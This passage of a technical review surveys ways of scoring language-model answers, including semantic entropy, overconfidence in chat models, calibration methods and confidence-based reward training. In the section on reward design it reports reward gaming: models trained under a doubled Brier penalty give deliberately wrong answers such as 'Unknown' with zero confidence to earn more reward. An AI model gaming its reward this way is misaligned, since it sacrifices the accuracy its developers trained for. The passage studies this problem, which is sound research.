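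Holtzman and colleagues suggest, but don't test, another reason why length normalisation can help. Token vocabularies contain pieces of text of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in a string is a crude measure of how rare the string is. Correcting for length would then partly correct for rarity, as the neutral prompt does.

### Why likelihood favours bland replies

String probability also favours bland replies in conversation. In the mid-2010s, researchers trained neural networks on messages and their replies, and these networks often answered "I don't know" whatever the message. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, attribute this to the usual practice of choosing the most probable reply given the message. "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of their training sentences, a large share for one string. Four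 stock replies made up 32% of their baseline network's output.

A stock reply can be the most probable one even if people rarely give it. Suppose a message asks what someone did at the weekend, and a thousand specific replies split a probability of 0.90 equally, so that each has a probability of 0.0009. If "I don't know" has a probability of 0.0045, it is five times as likely as any of them, even though people would give that reply less than once in 200 times. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that competition between wordings similarly contributes to bland output, because a specific answer has more competing wordings than a stock phrase.

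"I don't know" wins because people often say it, and it would win whether or not it was true. (Generic statements can also score highest because they are almost certain to be true, which is a separate problem.)

The correction that Li and colleagues propose is again based on mutual information. With S for the message and T for the reply, the network chooses the reply that maximises

$$\log P(T\mid S)-\lambda\log P(T)$$

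The weight λ works like King and Flanigan's β. At λ = 0 the score is the ordinary string probability, and at λ = 1 it is the full ratio, with the reply's overall probability in place of its probability after a neutral prompt. Human judges preferred the corrected replies. But P(T) is high for fluent sentences as well as common ones, so a strong penalty can produce ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore penalise only the first few words of each reply. They also tried generating candidates in the ordinary way and then favouring those from which the message is easiest to guess. "I don't know" scores poorly on this measure because it could follow almost any message.

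### "Surprisingly likely" answers

The same ratio might also help against popular misconceptions, which a model can repeat because people write them so often. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) takes the idea from research on surveys and crowdsourcing. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people to answer a question and predict what others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. For a language model, Goel divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a lone question mark, and calls answers with a high ratio "surprisingly likely". Goel also uses the example of the seat of the Dutch government, where the ratio makes up for The Hague being a much less common answer than Amsterdam.

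Goel tested the ratio on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit common falsehoods. Each question comes with a list of true and false answers, and a method succeeds if it picks a true one. These are the results for four of the seven models:

| Model | String probability | Length-normalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
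| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The ratio beat string probability on all seven models, by 9 to 24 percentage points, with the largest gain on LLaMA-2 7B. (In Goel's text, the 24-point gain is for the 70B model, but in the results table that model's gain is 21 points.) Length normalisation, which needs no neutral prompt, produced most of the same gain on the LLaMA models.

The gains look more modest next to random choice. On average, 3.47 of the 7.6 answers to a question are true, so picking at random would succeed about 46% of the time. String probability does worse than that on every model, and the ratio does only slightly better on the GPT-2 models. TruthfulQA also suits the method unusually well, because its false answers are popular by design. Goel noticed that accuracy could rise further when the selection almost ignored the question and favoured the answer with the lowest prior probability,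 which can't be a sound way to find the truth in general.

Goel therefore also ran two tests that were not built around misconceptions. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, the ratio added 5 to 9 points for every model. On COPA it made little difference. Five models gained 1 to 4 points, one stayed level and one lost a point. By contrast, length normalisation raised LLaMA-2 7B's score by 20 points on TruthfulQA but lowered it by 9 on StoryCloze and 13 on COPA.

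The ratio did badly on much the same kinds of question for each model. With LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy on questions that confuse two people with similar names rose from 4% to 74%, but in the "Misinformation" category it fell from 75% to 8%. In many of the categories where accuracy fell, the only true answer on the list is "I have no comment". Li and colleagues wanted to suppress stock replies like this, but here that removes the correct answer. Accuracy also fell on tautologies such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?", from 86% to 29%. Across the whole test, the ratio corrected 313 of LLaMA-2 7B's wrong answers but made 120 of its right answers wrong. Goel suggests requiring an answer to have a minimum probability given the question as well as a high ratio, but did not test this.

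The ratio's gains on multiple-choice tests were all measured on old models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA-2), and Goel deliberately used versions without chat training. The gains may not carry over to current chat models, because their later training changes the probabilities of their answers.

### Adding up the wordings of one meaning

Semantic entropy tackles the competition between wordings directly. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities within each group. They then measure how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

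$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid q)\,\ln P(c\mid q)$$

Here c is a group of answers with one meaning and q is the question. The result is 0 if every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings. In the Dutch example, the entropy over the four strings is 1.32. Grouping the three names leaves two meanings, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the entropy falls to 0.67.

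That is still close to 0.69, the maximum for two meanings, so a system that drops high-entropy questions would probably drop this one. A threshold of 0.5 on the probability of the meaning would keep The Hague. The results differ because semantic entropy measures how spread out the model's answers are across meanings, so The Hague and Amsterdam get the same score and it can't be used to choose between them.

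To group the answers, a smaller language model checks whether the two answers in each pair entail each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together if each implies the other as an answer to the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of these judgements by hand and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Ten samples from their largest model, OPT with 30 billion parameters, contained an average of 1.9 distinct meanings on TriviaQA questions it got right and 3.9 on those it got wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

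Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the test to 30 combinations of models and tasks. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. They also tried a version based on sampling frequency, which counts the samples in each group and ignores token probabilities. It did about as well, and it can be used when only a model's text output is available.

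Grouping can cause false discards. One question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model's answer, 1 October 1998, agreed with the reference answer, 1998. But some of its samples gave the full date and others just the year, and the method put them in separate groups because a year doesn't imply a full date. The entropy was therefore high, so the method flagged a correct answer as a likely error. A looser test of sameness would avoid this, but it could group a right answer with a wrong one.

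### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a case where a model gives five wrong answers with the same meaning, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks completely reliable. The paper explains that the score compares an answer only with the model's other answers, not with the facts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit and claimed only to detect "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

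Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well several scores separate correct answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that vary. They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all of them agreed with it in meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

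This collapse follows almost entirely from the definition. If all the samples agree, the entropy is zero, so a correct answer can tie with a self-consistent error but can't have lower entropy. This keeps the AUROC at 0.5 or below, except where a fresh set of samples happens to differ. The results for other scores are more informative. String probability had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.86 on varied errors but only 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC for P(True) also fell, but it stayed above 0.5 throughout.

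Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that wrong answers that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. If that pattern holds, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the errors as models improve.

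Such errors also occur when a model has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found wrong answers with high string probability and low semantic entropy on questions of this kind. Many correct answers had less certainty than these errors, so a threshold strict enough to remove the errors would remove those correct answers too. *HACK* (2025) found more errors with high certainty in Mistral models at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1, as expected when samples vary less. But Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at 0.5, so raising the temperature to expose repeated errors may make the score worse at separating other wrong answers from correct ones.

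In long answers, one error can make the next look more certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models against the web and computed semantic entropy for the unsupported ones. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims (10,900 against 2,858). Chakrabarti attributes the lower entropy to the earlier error becoming part of the model's context, from which the model continues fluently. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The comparison indicates that a threshold would miss more of the later errors, but because it leaves out supported claims, it doesn't show how many true claims the same threshold would discard.

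A second model can catch some of another model's repeated errors, because models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of a second model as it read the first model's answer. When they combined it with a similar classifier for the first model, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors in SciQ rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Unlike semantic entropy, this method requires answers marked right or wrong.

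## Why chat models overrate their own answers

P(True) and stated confidence don't split probability between different wordings of the same answer, because the model rates an answer that is already written out. But chat models tend to rate their own answers too highly.

Early work on P(True) was more encouraging. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and that P(True) was a promising guide to whether free-form answers were correct. P(True) worked better when the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question. Most of their experiments used base models, which are trained only to predict text.

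Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. Developers train the model on examples of good replies, then reward it for replies that people or other programs rate highly. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions was worse after post-training. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that several chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Stated confidence was still too high on SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately hard factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. Models' accuracy rose with their confidence but was well below it.

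### Separating post-training from the chat format

Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, a layout that marks which messages come from the user and which from the model. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in this format, so it was unclear whether the training or the format harmed calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the two separately. It used six open models whose developers have released both a base and a post-trained version: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 4 and 30 billion, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion.

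The experiment compared the base version with a plain prompt, the post-trained version with the same prompt, and the post-trained version in the chat template. The questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the confidence scores were the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. Post-training raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat template raised it to 0.22. Average accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%.

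On average, post-training caused about five-sixths of the increase in calibration error, but the share varies a lot between models. In the two Llama models, the template caused about half of the increase, while in the smaller Gemma model, post-training alone raised the error from 0.06 to 0.38.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations from other researchers for the harm done by post-training. The first is that reward models, which score replies during training, often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct. The second is "preference collapse", in which training towards the replies people prefer lowers the probability of alternatives that may also be right. The first explanation seems more relevant to stated confidence, and the second to token probabilities.

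### The same answer from the model or the user

The next experiment tested whether a model rates an answer more highly when the answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer. They tested every option in two versions of the prompt, once as the model's earlier reply and once in the user's message along with the question. They asked for confidence in three forms: P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

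The models rated answers higher when they were presented as the models' own. The average gap was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the six-model average for phrases, so individual models can exceed it. Qwen3 30B had a gap of 46 points, while Llama 3.1 70B's was less than 3.

Only one of the four options can be right, so the ratings for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the type of rating, they added up to an average of 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

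The table gives the average ECE on MMLU in each setting.

| Setting | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained, chat template, answer shown as the model's | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Post-trained, chat template, answer shown as the user's | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

These errors are much larger than the 0.22 for option probabilities, but they don't contradict Tian and colleagues. Option probabilities must add up to 1, whereas here the model rated each option separately and could rate all four highly, although three were wrong.

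The gap also appeared on GSM8K (a set of mathematics word problems), TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, where it averaged 8 to 20 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, had gaps of 8 to 22 points on MMLU. The direction of the gap is perhaps surprising, because chat models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which would have raised the ratings for the user's answers instead.

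Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect "ownership bias". They suggest that the model treats an answer presented as its own as credible because it would otherwise have written a different one. In ordinary use, having chosen an answer would be fairly good evidence that it is correct, since these models chose the right option 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The multiple-choice experiment made authorship uninformative by presenting all four options as the model's own, including those it would not have chosen. The measured gap may therefore overstate how much ownership misleads a model about answers it actually gave.

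The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and only the second introduces the question as one that comes with an answer. These differences are consistent with the ownership explanation, but they make it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the template alone.

To reduce this overrating, a system can present the model's answer in a new prompt as the user's and ask for a rating. This needs no training and works with text access alone. On MMLU, it cut the average ECE for phrases from 0.50 to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34. The benefit varied by model, as this error fell from 0.57 to 0.13 on Qwen3 30B but only from 0.45 to 0.43 on Llama 3.1 70B.

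The improved ratings are still weak. Because one option in four is correct, rating every option at 25% would give a Brier score of 0.188. With the remedy, the average Brier score was 0.181 for phrases, 0.208 for P(True) and 0.352 for percentages, so only the phrases did better than this uninformative rating, and only slightly. The remedy also lowers ratings for right and wrong answers alike, so a system that adopted it would need a new threshold to avoid discarding more correct answers than before. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether the remedy also helps to rank right answers above wrong ones.

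### Too confident on hard questions, too cautious on easy ones

Chat models are overconfident on average, but not on every kind of question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, most of them commercial, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence in their favoured answers was 88%, but only 79% of those answers were right. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Every model except the smallest was underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

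Psychologists have long observed the same "hard-easy effect" in people. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy that responds too little to changes in difficulty. If confidence falls by one point for every two-point fall in accuracy, it will be too low on easy tests and too high on hard ones, even if it is right on average.

The LifeEval test varies difficulty and keeps everything else the same. The model receives an American's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables give the true chance for each guess, for comparison. The average stated chance of being within 1 year was 34%, but the true chance was 10%. For 20 years, the stated chance averaged 81% and the true chance was 92%.

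On LifeEval, confidence followed the true chance much more closely in the five reasoning models (an average correlation of 0.94) than in the six chat models (0.48). But some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A language model judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. The hard-easy effect remained in the responses where the judge found no such evidence.

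Underconfidence on easy questions leads directly to false discards. The next table compares mean stated confidence with accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | SAT reading: confidence | SAT reading: accuracy | LSAT logic: confidence | LSAT logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 93% | 86% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 92% | 90% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 99% | 71% | 45% |
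| o3 | 76% | 98% | 82% | 97% |

Suppose a system discards answers with confidence below 0.8. GPT-4o's average confidence is just under this threshold on reading questions, which it nearly always gets right, and above it on logic puzzles, which it usually gets wrong. Only 4 of o3's 173 reading answers were wrong. Michael and colleagues don't say how many scored below 0.8, but if half did, at least 82 of those 86 were correct. That is about 95%, whereas fewer than 80% would be correct if the scores were calibrated.

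Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can't correct this for GPT-4o if it covers both tests at once, because the scores are in the wrong order between the tests. Recalibrating each test separately would work better, but the system would need marked answers of each kind and a way to recognise which kind a new question belongs to. (The logic results are also less certain than the others. After removing questions that any model failed to answer in a usable format, Michael and colleagues had only 86 logic puzzles left out of 230.)

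In HaluEval, one of the six sets, the prompt tells the model that it gave a set of prewritten answers earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 rated these answers at 96% on average and o3 rated them at 54%, while only 52% were correct. Michael and colleagues did not also present the answers as someone else's, so we can't tell how much of Claude's error came from being told the answers were its own, but the results do show that models differ widely.

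### When too many answers get the same score

Stated confidence often takes only a few values. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' ratings and 61% of the reasoning models' ratings were multiples of 5%. A threshold can't separate two answers with the same rating, so it keeps or drops all answers rated 95% together.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this bunching "saturation". They measured it for P(True), which can in principle take any value, using Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. In a third of all pairs of answers, both answers had exactly the same score. There would be that many ties if about 57% of the answers shared a single score. Most of the bunching was at the top of the scale, and even the strictest threshold that kept any answers accepted 24% of the wrong ones.

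P(True) still had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.82. It ranked the low-scoring answers below the rest, but it couldn't rank answers within the large group at the top, and an operator who wants very few errors has to choose from that group.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the token-based confidence of post-trained models, such as chat models, often approaches 1 as they get larger, while the confidence that base models express in words is more spread out.

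Stated confidence can also be nearly constant in current models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of how six models misjudge the age of authors, DeepSeek V4's ratings had a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 5. Claude Fable 5's ratings correlated weakly with correctness (0.12), while those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were higher when the model was wrong. The rating better indicated which model had answered than whether the answer was right. Guessing an author's age is an unusual task, though, and the models may do better on factual questions.

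Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found much better ranking on factual questions. They tested two models on 100 TriviaQA questions and corrected mistakes in the reference answers. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further samples. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few questions could change these figures noticeably. When the researchers asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, the ratings also moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

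### Asking about rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin trace much of the overconfidence to what they call suggestibility. When a model has little information about a claim, seeing the claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to accept it. In their example, a model that lacks information on when Kang Ji-hwan was born may give 60% to 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to 1990. These can't both be correct probabilities, because they add up to more than 100%. The totals of 198% and more that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found on MMLU are incoherent for the same reason.

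The method that Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose uses this incoherence to correct the score. The model generates several rival answers and rates each of them in a separate prompt. The system then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

$$c'=\frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\;c_0+\sum_i w_i c_i\right)}$$

In this formula, c₀ is the confidence in the original answer, and cᵢ is the confidence in rival i. The weight wᵢ is close to 1 for a rival that contradicts the original and differs from the other rivals, and lower for one that repeats another rival or is compatible with the original. A small entailment model, like the one used for semantic entropy, sets the weights. The maximum in the denominator keeps the correction from raising a score when the total is below 1.

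Correcting the confidence scores lets a threshold separate two answers that both started at 1.0. If the model gives the first answer's two rivals 0.9 and 0.6, the total is 2.5 and the corrected confidence is 0.4. If the second answer's only plausible rival gets 0.02, the corrected confidence is 0.98.

The full method, DINCO, averages this corrected score with the answer's frequency among repeated samples. The main tests used five rival answers and five samples. The table compares DINCO with other scores.

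| Score | Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Sampling frequency | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| String probability | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| DINCO | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

DINCO nearly eliminated saturation, with 99.8% of pairs on TriviaQA getting different scores. For this model, sampling alone couldn't match DINCO's calibration even with 100 samples, and DINCO took only 32% more compute than drawing ten. But on SimpleQA, plain string probability ranked GPT-4.1's answers slightly better than DINCO did.

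The benefit for ranking also depends on access to token probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a text-only version, in which GPT-4.1 is asked to list rival answers and state its confidence as a number. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.16, better than the 0.22 for sampling frequency, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.61 against 0.75. An operator with access only to text would therefore get better-calibrated scores from this version than from sampling frequency, but would make worse decisions about which answers to keep.

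Two kinds of mistake remain. If the model has learned a misconception firmly, it will give rival answers low ratings, and the wrong answer will keep its high score. Many correct answers to TriviaQA questions also had totals above 1, so the correction lowers the scores of some correct answers and could push them below a threshold. The entailment model's weights are meant to stop a rival that merely rewords the right answer from counting against it. Without these weights, the ECE of the corrected score on its own rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

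### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to report better confidence scores. Much of the current training for reasoning models rewards only correct answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it does nothing to lower the confidence of wrong answers.

In 2025 Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a reward that includes confidence, under the name RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model states a confidence c with its answer, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty:

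$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1-(1-c)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -c^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

At a confidence of 0.8, a correct answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p, the true chance of being correct, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also earns more reward by answering as accurately as it can. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues proved this for a whole class of proper scoring rules.

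The RLCR reward can be derived from thresholds. In the worked example, a threshold t matched a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer. Suppose a model with stated confidence c answers at every threshold below c and abstains at every higher one. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with a weight of 2(1 − t) on each, gives exactly the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that any continuous set of positive weights gives a reward with the same two incentives, provided the average is finite. A developer who cares most about high thresholds could therefore give them more weight.

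Using the Brier penalty alone would be a mistake. The average reward for an honest report is then −p(1 − p), which is equally high for certainly wrong and certainly right answers, so a model could earn the maximum by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained small models with several rewards to see whether this happens. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA, a test of reasoning over several texts, with some of the texts removed.

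| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The last row shows a partial version of the problem. With a double penalty, the average reward for an honest answer is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model can therefore earn more on questions it would probably get wrong by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Consistent with this incentive, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. Some of the trained models wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

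RLCR doesn't encourage this trick because the average reward for an honest answer always rises with the chance of being correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, gives a different reason: the Brier penalty can't exceed 1, while a logarithmic penalty has no limit. That can't be the full explanation, because the double Brier penalty is also limited and still encourages the trick, while Tan, Lin and colleagues constructed a reward with an unlimited logarithmic penalty that doesn't.

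RLCR also improved calibration in experiments. Training for correctness alone left Qwen2.5 3B clearly overconfident on a set of mathematics problems, while RLCR left it well calibrated with almost the same accuracy. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the method works on commercial models.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

A scoring rule rewards a model for giving an honest estimate, but the model still needs something to base that estimate on. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models use. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The training penalised the squared error of the prediction. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and each test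 used topics excluded from training.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the average correlation was 0.73. (Some of this gain could come from a change in method, because Yax and colleagues read the confidence from written numbers before training and from internal activations afterwards.)

They then compared the predictions with another quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

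$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\ln M}$$

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. It applies the idea of semantic entropy to listed options, with the scale reversed so that a higher score means lower entropy. If a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if not.

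On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic test questions being similar to the training questions. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency.

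They think the models learned two things. Early in training, the models learned to estimate how settled their answer was, which works on any subject. Later they also learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, and this knowledge didn't transfer. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022. They trained models to predict whether the models knew an answer, and these predictions were poorly calibrated on new tasks.

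Tan, Lin and colleagues tested their rewarded models on the kinds of question used in training, where Yax and colleagues would also expect good results. A model that reasons in writing before it states its confidence might transfer better to new kinds of question, because it can check its answer as it goes, but Yax and colleagues tested only direct answers.

A score that correlates with accuracy at 0.81 is still useful, and a threshold on it would remove many wrong answers. The threshold would tend to miss errors that a model makes consistently, which semantic entropy also misses.

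## Using confidence as a weight on beliefs and votes

A system can also use confidence to decide how much weight a statement gets when it conflicts with others. The system discards nothing in advance, so a low-confidence statement can still prevail if enough others support it. Researchers have used this approach to resolve contradictions among a model's statements and to weight votes among its answers.

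### Putting a price on each belief

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, asked a question-answering model whether simple sentences such as "a poodle is a dog" were true. They stored each answer as a "belief", with the model's confidence as its weight. They also supplied weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A program called a solver then labels every sentence true or false so that the total penalty is as small as possible:

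$$\lambda\sum_i w_i\,[\text{belief } i \text{ reversed}]+\sum_j v_j\,[\text{rule } j \text{ broken}]$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The confidence in belief i is wᵢ, and the weight of rule j is vⱼ. The scaling parameter λ sets the balance between the two sums. A higher λ gives more weight to keeping the model's answers and less to satisfying the rules. Kassner and colleagues chose λ using a separate set of marked sentences.

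Suppose the model gives "a poodle is a dog" a confidence of 0.9 and, wrongly, "a poodle has no tail" 0.95. The rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8. These three can't all stand, and with λ = 1 the possible repairs cost:

| Repair | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Break the rule that dogs have tails | 0.80 |
| Deny that a poodle is a dog | 0.90 |
| Accept that a poodle has a tail | 0.95 |

The solver breaks the rule and keeps the wrong belief. If the model's confidence in that belief had been only 0.6, the third repair would have had the lowest penalty and the solver would have corrected the belief.

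Changing λ can't fix the first case. When λ is below about 0.89, denying that a poodle is a dog carries the smallest penalty, so the solver adds a second error to the first. The wrong belief survives at every λ because λ scales the weights of both beliefs equally, so reversing the wrong one always carries the larger penalty.

Other beliefs can help a solver decide which of two conflicting beliefs to reverse. In BeliefBank, the model answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Reversing the first belief would have conflicted with others, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver correctly reversed the second.

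But neighbouring beliefs can also cause the solver to reverse a correct one. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.55 to the belief that a whale is a mammal, 0.9 to the belief that it has gills and 0.85 to the belief that it lays eggs. Under two rules, each with a weight of 0.8, no mammal has gills and no mammal lays eggs. To keep the correct belief, the solver would have to break each rule or reverse the belief that conflicts with it, for a total penalty of at least 1.6. The penalty for reversing the correct belief is 0.55, so the solver labels it false. It would do the same if the confidence in that belief were 0.99. A threshold of 0.6 would also have discarded the correct belief at 0.55, but the system would then have had no answer to whether a whale is a mammal, whereas the solver gives it the wrong answer.

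Kassner and colleagues found a case in which several weak rules together outweighed a strong one. Their model correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" false, but it also labeled true the claims that rats catch mice and have tails. The weak rules linked such traits to cats, while the strong rule was that a rat is not a feline.

Adding raw confidences lets weak evidence accumulate too easily. If the confidences were calibrated and independent, the probability of a set of labels would be the product of c for each belief kept and 1 − c for each belief reversed. Reversing a belief would then lower the log probability by ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.94 at a confidence of 0.95, 0.41 at 0.6 and 0 at 0.5. Reversing two beliefs at 0.6 would lower it by 0.81, much less than reversing a single belief at 0.95. With raw confidences, the two beliefs add up to 1.2 and outweigh the single one. Using logarithms doesn't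 fix the other problem in the rat example, which is that having a tail and catching mice are not independent evidence of being a cat.

### Consistency and accuracy

BeliefBank's test set had 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants. The solver raised the share of applicable rules that the beliefs satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%, and raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8. (F1 combines the share of accepted sentences that are true with the share of true sentences that the system accepts.) Showing the model related beliefs before each new question raised F1 further, to 86.6.

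These gains are probably larger than they would be on an independent test. Kassner and colleagues labelled some of the sentences by hand and inferred the other labels with the same rules that the solver applies, so a belief that obeys the rules is more likely to match its label. The model also made mostly the kind of error that the method is good at catching, which was accepting false sentences such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. The solver can catch many of these errors with rules that forbid one thing from being two incompatible kinds of thing.

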